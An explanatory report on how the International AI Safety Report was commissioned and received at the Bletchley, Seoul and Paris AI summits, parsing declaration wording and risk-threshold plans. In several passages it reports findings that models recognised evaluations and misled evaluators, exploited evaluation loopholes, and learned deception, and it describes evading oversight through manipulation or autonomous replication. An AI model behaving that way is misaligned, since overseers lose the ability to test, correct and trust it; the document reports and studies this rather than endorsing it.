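# The International AI Safety Report in the declarations and outcomes of the AI summits

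## What is the report, and what did the summits ask it to do?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what the most advanced AI systems can do, what harm may result and how well the known safeguards work. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs it. The UK government commissioned the report in November 2023, at the first of a series of international AI summits, and an edition has come out shortly before each summit since: Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026).

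Each summit also produced its own texts. The best known are the declarations, which state governments' shared intentions but are not legally binding. Much the same group of governments therefore receives a scientific assessment and, within days or weeks, decides whether to endorse a political text. There is no guarantee that the drafters of the political text will draw on the assessment, partly because of how the assessment was commissioned.

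### The commission at Bletchley Park

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The governments' agenda included building a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks from these models and keeping it current as the models grew more capable. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The declaration does not mention a report, a chair or an advisory panel.

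The UK, as host, introduced the report a day later in a separate statement. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries represented had agreed to support an international, independent and inclusive "State of the Science" report. The UK presented this as part of the Declaration's commitment to shared understanding. The two lists of countries differ slightly, as Mexico is on the list for the report but not the one for the Declaration.

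Under the UK's statement as host, the report was to summarise the best existing research without producing new material, identify priorities for further research, and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. It was to come out before the next summit. The UK hoped it would inform policy at home and abroad and complement work at the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative.

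These terms required the writers to follow the summit calendar, but they didn't require the next host to put the report on the agenda or governments to respond to its findings. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) comes closest to such a requirement. It records that participants wanted future decisions on AI safety to rest on appropriate evidence, and that digital ministers had committed to working together on the report. This general expectation doesn't specify what a later summit should do with any particular finding.

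In practice, the UK has organised the work. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned Bengio, and the secretariat is based in the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, with further staff at Mila, Bengio's Quebec AI institute. The Crown owns the published editions. Neither the commissioning statement nor the rules of procedure gives a budget. In the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the page that accompanied the first full report, the UK promised to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a suitable long-term international home. The secretariat was still in London when the second report came out a year later.

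Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair, Bengio, has final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, down to the wording. The secretariat recruits, convenes meetings, collates comments and advises on making the text suitable for a policy audience. These rules support the claim that no government or company could dictate the text. The UK government's broader claim, that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the first report, is too strong if taken literally. Government officials commented on drafts, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed them, and the writers took up comments where they saw fit.

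### The editions and their findings

The writers have published three reports, with two shorter updates between the second and the third. The report's name and scope changed over that time.

| Edition | Published | Title | Scope | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI: Interim Report | General-purpose AI: capabilities, a wide range of risks, technical safeguards | Seoul, May 2024 |
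| First report | 29 January 2025 | International AI Safety Report | The same field in more depth, with a new discussion of open-weight models | Paris, February 2025 |
| First key update | October 2025 | First Key Update: Capabilities and Risk Implications | Changes in capabilities and selected risks since January 2025 | None directly; between Paris and New Delhi |
| Second key update | 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update: Technical Safeguards and Risk Management | Changes in safeguards and risk management since January 2025 | None directly; between Paris and New Delhi |
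| Second report | 3 February 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2026 | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of capabilities | New Delhi, February 2026 |

Seventy-five experts produced the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), in about six months. It described AI capabilities as growing rapidly by many measures, but experts disagreed on whether further progress would be slow or extremely fast. AI was already causing harm through scams, fake media and biased decisions. Researchers disputed the likelihood of graver dangers, including AI-enabled biological attacks and a loss of human control over AI. No existing technique could give a quantitative guarantee of safety. On its page for the report, which has the same title, the UK government singled out the poor understanding of how these systems work internally as a research priority.

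By January 2025 the report had 96 contributors. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) reported new evidence on AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and noted that one major company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". The edition's central idea is the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early on thin evidence may choose useless measures, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. The report also listed the question of what risk thresholds should trigger protective measures among those on which researchers most needed progress. Writing stopped on 5 December 2024, and Bengio added a note on test results that the AI company OpenAI published afterwards for a new model, o3, which beat all earlier models on several of the hardest tests.

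That lag is the reason for the two updates. The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) said the field was moving too fast for one publication a year. It attributed much of the year's progress to new training methods that lead models to work through a problem in steps. It reported that the best systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, but that success on realistic workplace tasks remained low. It also reported that in a few laboratory studies, models had recognised that they were being evaluated and had produced outputs that misled the evaluators.

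The second update, which the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025) dates to 25 November, focused on safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, found that developers were layering protections so that one could fail without causing a disaster, but sophisticated attackers still got through about half the time when given ten attempts. At least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the tests and protections a developer intends to apply as its models grow more capable. The number of companies with these frameworks had more than doubled within the year.

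The second full report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. It found that capabilities were still rising but were "jagged", with systems excelling at hard problems and failing at some simple ones. Models had become harder to test reliably before release because they more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. Most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. At least 700 million people used leading systems every week, but adoption was probably still below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

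After consultation, Bengio narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of capabilities, partly to complement the work of a new UN scientific panel. It left out the topics of bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the first report had covered. So a passage on AI's energy use in a 2026 declaration has no counterpart in the 2026 report, though it may well have one in the 2025 report.

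### What "backed by 30 countries" means

The press release from Bengio's office, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), describes the second report as "backed by" its Expert Advisory Panel. Over 30 governments and international bodies nominated the panel's members, but the governments did not approve the text, and the procedure has no stage at which they could.

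Each government nominates a person to the panel. The nominees read drafts and advise the Chair, and in the second report Bengio and colleagues describe their contribution as "technical feedback only". According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* pages, in July 2025 Canada's nominee was its chief science adviser, China's was a professor at its Academy of Sciences, Japan's was a senior executive of Sony, and the United States' was a lawyer in its Department of Commerce. The seats of Australia and the Philippines were vacant. Members are also asked to share and promote the findings in their own countries, which gives the report a route into governments without obliging them to heed it.

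The first report had nominees from exactly 30 countries, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN. The figure of "over 30" for the second report includes organisations, as its list of contributors names 29 countries and the same three organisations. The missing country is the United States, which declined to back that edition.

The panel meets at least twice for each report, and the Chair and secretariat try to bring its members to consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides, and members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The UK government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in a press release as one of the models for the guiding principles, but governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, and this report has no such step. In the interim report, one of the 32 panel members, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, recorded a differing view.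 He found the general tone "excessively negative" and feared that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also asked for future editions to cover effects on education and democratic processes, and the role of human rights assessments. That the other 31 recorded no differing view is little evidence of their governments' positions, because the nominees held that right as advisers.

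A minister from the country hosting the next summit has publicly welcomed each edition in a foreword. A Korean minister wrote one for the interim report, a French minister and her British counterpart co-signed one for the first report, and an Indian minister contributed one to the second. But a foreword does not commit a government to anything, and each edition carries a disclaimer separating its content from the views of the governments that supported it.

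Because the report is barred from making recommendations, a summit declaration has none to adopt. The report may state that attackers defeat safeguards half the time within ten attempts, but it must leave others to argue whether governments should then demand better safeguards, restrict some models or wait. The ban protects the report's standing with governments that disagree on regulation, but a negotiator who wants to use a finding has to propose a policy response and win support for it.

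### How governments agree a declaration

Summit declarations are usually negotiated like those of other diplomatic meetings, though no treaty sets the procedure. The host government writes a first draft, which reflects what it wants its summit to be known for. It circulates the draft to the other delegations, which propose changes, sometimes until the last night. Since the host generally wants as many endorsements as possible, one determined government can often get a sentence softened or removed. Each government then decides whether to endorse the final text. Parliaments do not ratify it, and a government that ignores it faces embarrassment at most.

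This process affected the wording of the Bletchley Declaration. The governments qualified its mention of classifying risks with "where appropriate" and a reference to national circumstances and legal frameworks. New Zealand joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

The host writes a chair's summary in its own name, as an account of the discussion. In its summary of Bletchley, the UK government wrote that all countries in attendance "welcomed" the planned report. That statement carries less weight than it would have in the Declaration, where the other governments would have had to agree to it.

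Much of the bargaining over a declaration concerns verbs. These have no official definitions, and their meaning can shift with context, but diplomats use a few of them in fairly settled ways. To "note" or "take note of" something is to acknowledge that it exists. In UN usage, "takes note of" implies neither approval nor disapproval, so delegations often settle on it when some dislike a document and others insist on mentioning it. To "recognise" something is to accept that it is true or has value. At Bletchley, the governments recognised that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. To "welcome" something is to approve of it, and the governments welcomed existing international efforts to cooperate on AI. To "commend" is warmer still. It means praising the people who did the work, and can suggest that others should use it. In the chair's summary,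 the UK and other participants commended bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI.

None of these verbs obliges anyone to act. Governments use "resolve" or "commit" to state an intention to do something, as when they resolved at Bletchley to support a research network, but even then the promise is political rather than legal.

The object of the verb matters as much as the verb itself. Governments that "welcome the International AI Safety Report" approve of its existence and probably of its quality, but do not thereby accept each finding. If they "welcome efforts to build scientific understanding", they may mean the report, a UN body, or nothing in particular.

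### Four levels of use

A summit can use the report in four ways, which ask progressively more of governments. The example sentences here are invented.

1. **The report is presented at the event.** Someone explains it to the participants, and the agreed text need not mention it. *"On the first afternoon, Professor Bengio briefed ministers on the report."*
2. **An agreed text names the report.** *"We welcome the publication of the International AI Safety Report."*
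3. **An agreed text repeats a finding.** *"We recognise that tests before release do not reliably predict how an AI system will behave in use."*
4. **A commitment rests on a finding.** *"Since tests before release are unreliable, as the report found, we will each require developers to disclose serious incidents within 30 days."*

The levels do not always come in order. A declaration can repeat a finding without naming the report, and this is where readers are most likely to infer influence that may not exist.

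The report and a summit declaration can share wording because both drew on a common source. In November 2023, before any of the report was written, the governments at Bletchley had already described risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, disinformation, and problems of control. A later declaration with the same list may be following the Bletchley Declaration. The report has also borrowed from the declarations. Bengio and colleagues quote the Bletchley Declaration's sentence on the particular dangers at the frontier to justify their focus on emerging risks. Much of what the report describes, such as the companies' safety frameworks, was public before the writers summarised it, so a negotiator could have learned of it from a company or a national safety institute.

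Stronger evidence that the report influenced a declaration would be an explicit citation, a distinctive figure or phrase such as "evidence dilemma", or a series of drafts in which the wording changed after an edition came out. Drafts of declarations seldom become public. If a declaration doesn't mention the report, that is also weak evidence that negotiators ignored it, since a negotiator may have read it closely and failed to persuade the others to mention it.

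## What did the Seoul summit do with the interim report?

Governments at the AI Seoul Summit named the interim report in the annex to the Seoul Declaration and in a ministers' statement, but they did not tie any commitment in either text to the report's findings. The UK and South Korea co-hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired an online session for national leaders, who agreed the declaration and its annex. Digital ministers met in person in Seoul on the second day and agreed their own statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) contains all three texts.

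### How the hosts presented the report

A month before the Seoul summit, the hosts announced in the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024) that the first edition of the report would accompany the event. They also put innovation and the fair sharing of AI's benefits on the agenda alongside safety. Lee Jong-Ho, Korea's science minister, hoped for stronger cooperation on all three. The report could help with only part of this agenda, because Bengio had limited it to risks and technical ways of reducing them, without a full account of AI's benefits.

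The interim report came out on Friday 17 May, one working day before the leaders met. In a UK government press release issued that day, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised that Bengio's work would play "a substantial role informing our discussions" in Seoul. The release described the report as "new research supported by over 30 nations". It was not new research, which the commission had ruled out, and the description overstated the support, since 30 countries had nominated advisers without approving the text. The release did acknowledge that experts disagreed about what current systems can do, how they will develop, and how likely the extreme risks are.

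Lee wrote in his foreword that the report would provide "vital groundwork for global collaboration". He hoped that the experts' discussions would lead to ways of reducing risk that suited both developed and developing countries.

In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his own site, Bengio (2024) says the report was delivered at the summit on 22 May, the day of the ministers' meeting. The UK government also says it was presented in Seoul. Neither source describes the session or how ministers responded. On this evidence, the report reached the first level of use, presentation at the event. Donelan's statement that it would play a "substantial role" remains a forecast by one of the hosts.

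### The leaders' Declaration and its annex

Ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US) and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration, a short text about international cooperation. In it, the leaders call safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", but they do not mention the report.

The leaders did mention several other documents in the Declaration. They welcomed the OECD's updated AI principles and a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and they noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary company pledges. They also looked forward to the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, so they had no general objection to naming an expert report in the Declaration. They may have thought the interim report belonged in the annex, which deals with science and which they welcomed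 in the Declaration's fourth paragraph.

The annex is the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the same eleven parties agreed to. In paragraph 2.1, the leaders acknowledge that AI safety policy needs a reliable and reproducible body of evidence. In paragraph 2.2, they affirm that they intend to use and encourage a shared view of the science, drawn from assessments "such as the International AI Safety Report", a name the report officially took only in January 2025. This shared view is meant "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate", and to enable safe innovation in line with each government's own framework.

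No other passage agreed in Seoul connects the report so closely with policy. To "align" policies is ambitious because it suggests that countries reading the same evidence should adopt similar rules. But almost every other phrase in the sentence weakens the promise. "Affirm our intention" is weaker than "resolve" or "commit". The words "such as" make the report an example, so a government could keep its word by relying on another assessment. "Respective", "where appropriate" and the reference to national frameworks leave each government to decide whether the evidence should affect its policy. The leaders set no date and established no way to check what anyone had done.

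Paragraph 2.2 belongs at the second level of use, where an agreed text names the report. It does not reach the fourth level, although it links the report to action, because the leaders did not act on a finding from the report. They promised to use assessments in general, which they could have done without reading this one.

The rest of the annex covers practical cooperation between publicly funded research bodies, such as sharing information about models and building common tests. The same ten countries and the EU had already discussed safety testing with leading AI companies on the second day at Bletchley, according to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which the annex refers to. After six months of shared work, this small group could probably agree on warmer language about common science than a larger one could, whatever its members thought of the report.

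### The ministers' statement

On the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It is much longer than the Declaration, with a part for each of the three themes and a closing part called "Way Forward". The report comes up in paragraph W2 of that closing part, where the ministers do three things.

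First, the ministers "note the publication" of the interim report and its work towards a shared, evidence-based understanding of frontier AI's risks. "Note" doesn't imply approval, whereas in the paragraph just above they "commend" the UK and South Korea for their work as co-chairs. They do, however, call the report "independent" and describe its purpose in friendly terms. Some delegations may have had reservations, or ministers may equally have not wanted to praise an interim document five days after it came out. It is impossible to tell which without the drafts.

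Second, the ministers "resolve to work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk". "Resolve" is the strongest verb in the paragraph, but the commitment covers any evidence-based report on AI risk, and the ministers did not mention money, staff or a permanent host for this one.

Third, the signatories "look forward to" the final version ahead of the Paris summit. By signing the statement, France, the next host, accepted that the report would be ready for its summit, but did not agree to put it on the agenda or in the Paris text.

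W2 is again at the second level. The ministers discuss risk earlier, under "Safety", without referring to the report or any other scientific source.

The UK government described the interim report more warmly than W2 did. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, its press release at the close of the summit, said the report would "continue to underpin this shared approach to AI safety science". The release led with the ministers' plans on risk thresholds and did not mention the report until near the end. It quotes Donelan and Lee at some length, but neither names the report. Donelan spoke of a second phase of AI safety work in which the world would take "concrete steps", and Lee spoke of the safety institutes and low-power AI chips. The UK government's web page for the event, *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does list the interim report among the featured items, next to the agreements.

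### Who did not sign

All 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement had nominated someone to the report's Expert Advisory Panel. Brazil, China and Ireland also had nominees but did not sign, though all three had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. Mexico and New Zealand signed in Seoul although they had not been among the original countries at Bletchley.

The UK government reported that China took part in person, with representatives from government, universities, civil society and companies, and joined the ministers' discussion of safety. The UK gave no reason for China's absence from the list. Rejection of the report is an unlikely reason, given what the Chinese contributors had said about it. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's nominee, said in the UK government's release of 17 May that the writers had taken up his major suggestions. Andrew Yao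 of Tsinghua University, a senior adviser, called the report "timely and authoritative".

The UK release does not discuss Brazil or Ireland. Nothing on record links Ireland's absence to the view of Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, who had found the interim report too negative but commented as an adviser. Ireland is also a member of the EU, which did sign.

Eleven parties accepted the stronger sentence on the report, about guiding and aligning policy, and 28 accepted the weaker one, which notes the report's publication. India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, for example, joined only the second. Two passages are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect this difference when a host wants many signatures and any government can ask for a softer verb.

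### Where the language on risk could have come from

The ministers could have repeated the report's findings without citing it, so their description of the risks needs checking against the report. They are most specific in paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4. In paragraph 1.3, they recognise that severe risks could arise from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. In paragraph 1.4, they say the same of a model with the ability or tendency to evade human oversight. It might do so by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means roughly that a system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there as conditions change.

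The interim report and the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration are the obvious places to look for earlier versions of these ideas.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Interim report, 17 May 2024 | Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Particular concern about biotechnology, but no mention of weapons | No clear evidence that current systems help more than the internet does; future threats hard to rule out | Severe risk possible if a model gives meaningful help |
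| Chemical weapons | No mention | No assessment, for lack of research | Same treatment as biological weapons |
| Loss of human control | "Unintended issues of control" | No significant risk from current systems; experts divided about future ones | Severe risk possible if a model evades oversight |
| Autonomous replication | No mention | One of several capabilities that could raise the risk of losing control | One of the ways to evade oversight |
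| Cyberattacks | Particular concern | Current systems manage basic tasks; no substantial evidence that they can automate sophisticated ones | No mention |

The language on chemical weapons cannot rest on the interim report, which does not assess chemical, radiological and nuclear risks on the ground that too little scientific work existed. The report mentions in passing that specialised AI tools can generate plausible new toxic molecules, but it draws no conclusion about weapons. A more likely source is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which the ministers cite in the same paragraph. The 2004 resolution aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their "means of delivery" away from non-state actors. The ministers used the terms "means of delivery" and "non-state actors", which diplomats who work on weapons control would have known for years.

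The report did assess biological weapons, but found little evidence on whether AI gives a would-be attacker "uplift", meaning help beyond what an internet search already provides. Few studies had tested this, and their results were mixed. They had looked at access to information, but an attacker would also have to make the pathogen, turn it into a weapon and deliver it, which takes practical laboratory skill. No study had measured whether AI helps with that. Bengio concluded that current systems presented no clear threat and that future ones were hard to judge. The ministers wrote only that severe risks "could" arise from a "potential" capability, which is compatible with his conclusion, but their statement does not show how little evidence there was.

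The ministers' mention of autonomous replication is the best evidence that the interim report influenced them. The phrase is absent from the Bletchley Declaration, but Bengio lists the ability to "autonomously replicate and adapt" among the capabilities that could make a loss of control more likely. The ministers also mention deception, and Bengio reports cases in which AI systems had learned, without instruction, to create false beliefs in others because it served a goal.

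Still, the report was summarising ideas already in circulation. It cites three earlier works for its list of dangerous capabilities and marks two of them as coming wholly or largely from AI companies. Officials who dealt with those companies, or with the UK's AI Safety Institute, could have learned the phrase from them.

The five days between publication and signature also seem too short for the published text to have had much effect on a statement that 28 parties had to agree on. A draft is more likely to have influenced it. The Expert Advisory Panel received a near-final version, and some of its members worked in the governments concerned, including Saif Khan at the US Department of Commerce and Juha Heikkilä in the European Commission's digital department. The UK hosted the report's secretariat and co-hosted the summit. Panel members or secretariat staff could have carried the report's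 language into the negotiations, though no published record shows that anyone did.

The ministers called for action against "the full spectrum of AI risks", but the two they examined in detail, weapons and loss of control, were ones Bengio had treated as uncertain and disputed. He had treated scams, fake intimate images and biased decisions as relatively well documented. The ministers also left out cyberattacks and disinformation, which governments had singled out at Bletchley. One reason may be that they were looking for risks that could justify a threshold, where the scale of a possible harm matters more than evidence that it is happening now.

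They were also firmer than the report about control. Bengio reported that some experts thought a loss of control implausible and others thought it likely, while a third group considered it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. He added that nobody had an agreed method for settling the question. None of this disagreement is in the ministers' statement. They note the importance of gathering more data on highly autonomous systems, and in the same sentence acknowledge "the necessity of preventing" the misuse or misalignment of such systems. (A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.)

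The ministers did not necessarily misread the science. Bengio had written that policymakers must themselves judge how cautious to be about ambiguous risks, and a government can reasonably prepare for a danger that half the experts doubt. But that judgement was the ministers' own and can't be attributed to the report. The passages could count as the third level of use, where an agreed text repeats a finding from the report, but the case is weak for replication and deception and fails for chemical weapons. The ministers' calls for more data are the closest match to the report's general message, but governments at Bletchley had already said that deeper understanding was "especially urgent".

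### The plan for risk thresholds

The ministers' main promise, in paragraph W3, was to work with companies, universities and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". They would also define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They aimed to develop proposals "for consideration in advance of the AI Action Summit in France", which was less than nine months away.

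Governments might agree, for example, that a model crosses a threshold of this kind once it can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Its developer would then need safeguards strong enough to bring the risk back down, and a regulator would know when to ask for them. In paragraph 1.2, the ministers wrote that judging whether a model has crossed a threshold could take into account its capabilities, its safeguards and how well they withstand attack, the setting in which people use it, and how many people it reaches.

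Some accounts made the plan sound more definite than it was. The UK government announced that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds", and the headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a news report on the statement, described the countries as setting "red lines". The ministers used neither phrase. Crossing one of their thresholds would not rule a model out, because they defined severity by what would happen without safeguards. Donelan said that companies would set limits beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out where risks become severe. Computer Weekly also observed that the statement lacked specificity. The ministers did not say who would lead the work or which body would consider the proposals. They hoped to have proposals by Paris but set no date for agreeing them.

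The interim report's short discussion of thresholds shows why the task was hard. It describes how nuclear regulators set numerical limits. An operator may have to show, for instance, that the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant is below one in a million. Such limits let a publicly accountable body decide how much risk is acceptable, in terms that outsiders can check. For general-purpose AI, however, methods of quantifying risk were at a very early stage and might never suit some harms, such as bias and misinformation.

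Some developers had therefore begun to use capability thresholds, which require specified protections if a model gains a specified ability. Developers can set these thresholds before the ability appears, but Bengio wrote that more work was needed to find out whether anyone can do so accurately and whether following them keeps risk at an acceptable level.

W3 covers both kinds of threshold, so the ministers had taken on a problem that the report describes as open. The plan and the report overlap in subject, but the plan does not reach the fourth level of use, where a commitment rests on a finding, because the report's findings would have supported a longer timetable at least as well as this one. The companies are a more likely source for the plan, since several already had thresholds of their own and 16 had promised the day before to set them.

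The ministers seem to have known that they were acting before they had enough evidence. At the start of W3 they acknowledge the need for more data on certain risks and, "at the same time", the need for proactive measures against capabilities that could cause severe harm. Eight months later, in January 2025, Bengio described the same tension as the "evidence dilemma", the term used in the report.

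China did not sign the statement, and its absence mattered most for the thresholds. According to the interim report, general-purpose AI development was concentrated in a few Western countries and China. Thresholds agreed only among the signatories would have left out the government responsible for some of the leading developers, unless China joined later. The UK said it looked forward to further engagement with China before the Paris summit.

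The first full report, published shortly before the ministers' deadline, still treated the choice of thresholds as an open question, and the governments' plan lapsed at the Paris summit.

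## Why does the Paris statement not mention the first full report?

No government has explained why the statement from the Paris summit leaves out the International AI Safety Report. Most likely, France, the host, wanted a summit about putting AI to use and regarded the scientific review as work already started at the Bletchley summit. Pressure from the United States is a weaker explanation, since the report was already missing from a draft dated 30 January 2025, eleven days before the summit opened.

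President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, held at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025.

### What the governments signed

Fifty-eight states, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the Paris statement, according to the list the Prime Minister of Canada published with the text. Other lists differ slightly. The French presidency's version of 11 February, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia and adds organisations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face. China, Brazil and Ireland signed in Paris but had not signed the ministers' statement in Seoul.

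The statement discusses safety in the fifth of its six paragraphs. The signatories write that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits in international cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promise to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity (roughly, the reliability of what people read and see), which is the only time the statement uses the word "risks".

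In Seoul, ministers had looked forward to the final version of the report ahead of the Paris summit, and it came out twelve days before the opening. But the only scientific panel the signatories named in Paris was the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which did not exist yet. In the statement's fourth paragraph, they reaffirmed their commitment to start it.

The Paris statement praises Bletchley, where the UK commissioned the report, but does not name the report itself. The praise is too general to count as a mention, since it would apply equally to everything else that began at Bletchley, and the signatories did single out the voluntary commitments. The Paris text therefore does not reach the second of the four levels of use, which requires an agreed text to name the report.

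The Paris statement does not reach the third level either, because it contains no recognisable finding from the report. The closest overlap is on energy. The first report covered AI's environmental impact, and the signatories describe Paris as the first summit to discuss AI and energy. But they draw no conclusion about how much energy AI uses, and they welcome an observatory with the International Energy Agency for further evidence.

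The statement is short, at 799 words by the count of an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025), but it mentions UN resolutions, a UNESCO recommendation, the African Union's AI strategy, four forthcoming events, and the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. Lack of space is therefore a weak explanation for leaving out the report. Nearly everything the statement mentions is the work of established intergovernmental bodies. The report had a temporary secretariat in London and no permanent host institution, which may have made it easier to overlook.

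The number of signatories may also have made a mention of the report less likely. Thirty countries had nominated someone to the report's Expert Advisory Panel, and one of them, the United States, did not sign in Paris. At least half of the 58 states that did sign therefore had no nominee and little reason to ask for a mention. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, observes that inviting more than 100 countries made consensus much harder. However, many of the signatories had not been at Bletchley or Seoul and still agreed to commend both summits.

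### The leaked draft

*Leaked*, an article published on the AI news site Transformer the week before the summit, reproduces the draft of 30 January in full. The signed text is almost identical to that draft, and its paragraph on safety is the same word for word. The number of countries taking part, "XX" in the draft, became "over 100". The French presidency's version also gained footnotes, one limiting the statement to civil uses of AI and another naming the nine founders of a new platform for public-interest AI.

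The draft is dated one day after the report came out, so by itself it shows little about how the drafters reacted. EU records cover a longer period, because the European Commission negotiated for the EU and had to keep member governments informed. Except for the leaked draft's date, the dates for the statement in this table come from the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) and *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

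| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2024 | EU governments authorise the Commission to negotiate summit statements |
| 5 December 2024 | Bengio's team stops writing the report |
| 14 and 21 January 2025 | EU governments discuss drafts of the statement |
| 29 January 2025 | The report comes out |
| 30 January 2025 | Date on the leaked draft |
| 31 January 2025 | EU governments discuss another draft |
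| 4 February 2025 | The Commission submits a "final version", revised after governments' comments |
| 6 February 2025 | EU governments approve it |
| 10–11 February 2025 | The summit |

EU governments therefore discussed the statement two days after the report's publication and could still send written comments. Even the version of 4 February wasn't quite final. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which officials circulated on 7 February, has a sentence about "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The signed text instead has a sentence, already in the leaked draft, that takes note of discussions in international forums. The wording was still changing in the last days, so adding a clause about the report was possible until very late.

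The comparison rules out the explanation that American negotiators removed a reference to the report at the summit itself. It does not show that the drafters were unaware of the report or had ignored it. Members of the Expert Advisory Panel had read it before publication, and ministers had known since May 2024 that it was coming. The drafters could also have welcomed the report without reading it. The drafts of 14 and 21 January are not public, so the drafters may have added a reference and removed it before 30 January. There is no record of a government asking for one.

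### Where the report did appear

The report was easy to find in Paris that week, though mostly outside the main hall. France had helped launch it. In the UK government's press release of 29 January, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, praised the work of Bengio's team and called for it to continue "in the long term in the general interest". The government also promised in the release that the findings would inform "crucial discussions" at the summit.

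Bengio presented the report on 6 February at the École Normale Supérieure, a university in Paris, as scientists opened the week of events around the summit. He warned that the race between technology companies could have "harmful" effects, according to The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025).

Bengio presented the report again on 11 February, the day the leaders met, at a conference that Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank on digital policy, held with Microsoft and the business group Impact AI. Van de Blankevoort (2025) summarised the talk in *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety*. Bengio told the audience that the report had no political aim, made no recommendations and set no priorities. He then went further than the report could, saying that companies were investing too little in safety because competition pushed them towards capabilities,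 and that liability or the threat of legal action might change this. He spoke as both neutral Chair and advocate in the same session, and a wary official could have found the two roles hard to separate.

The speakers on the panel that followed came from Microsoft, the non-profit Partnership on AI, the OECD and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They were friendly to the report, but all agreed that the most pressing problem was still the lack of a global scientific consensus on AI's risks and how to evaluate and reduce them. Denise Wong of the Singapore institute called the report "a first step in this direction".

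According to the UK Government, the report "was presented at the AI Action Summit", which is true if the summit includes its side events. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence and security think tank, describes discussion of the report as "relegated to a back room". Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* likewise complains that the organisers pushed it into a side event. Paris thus reached only a weak form of the first level of use, presentation at the event. No account describes Bengio briefing the leaders' session.

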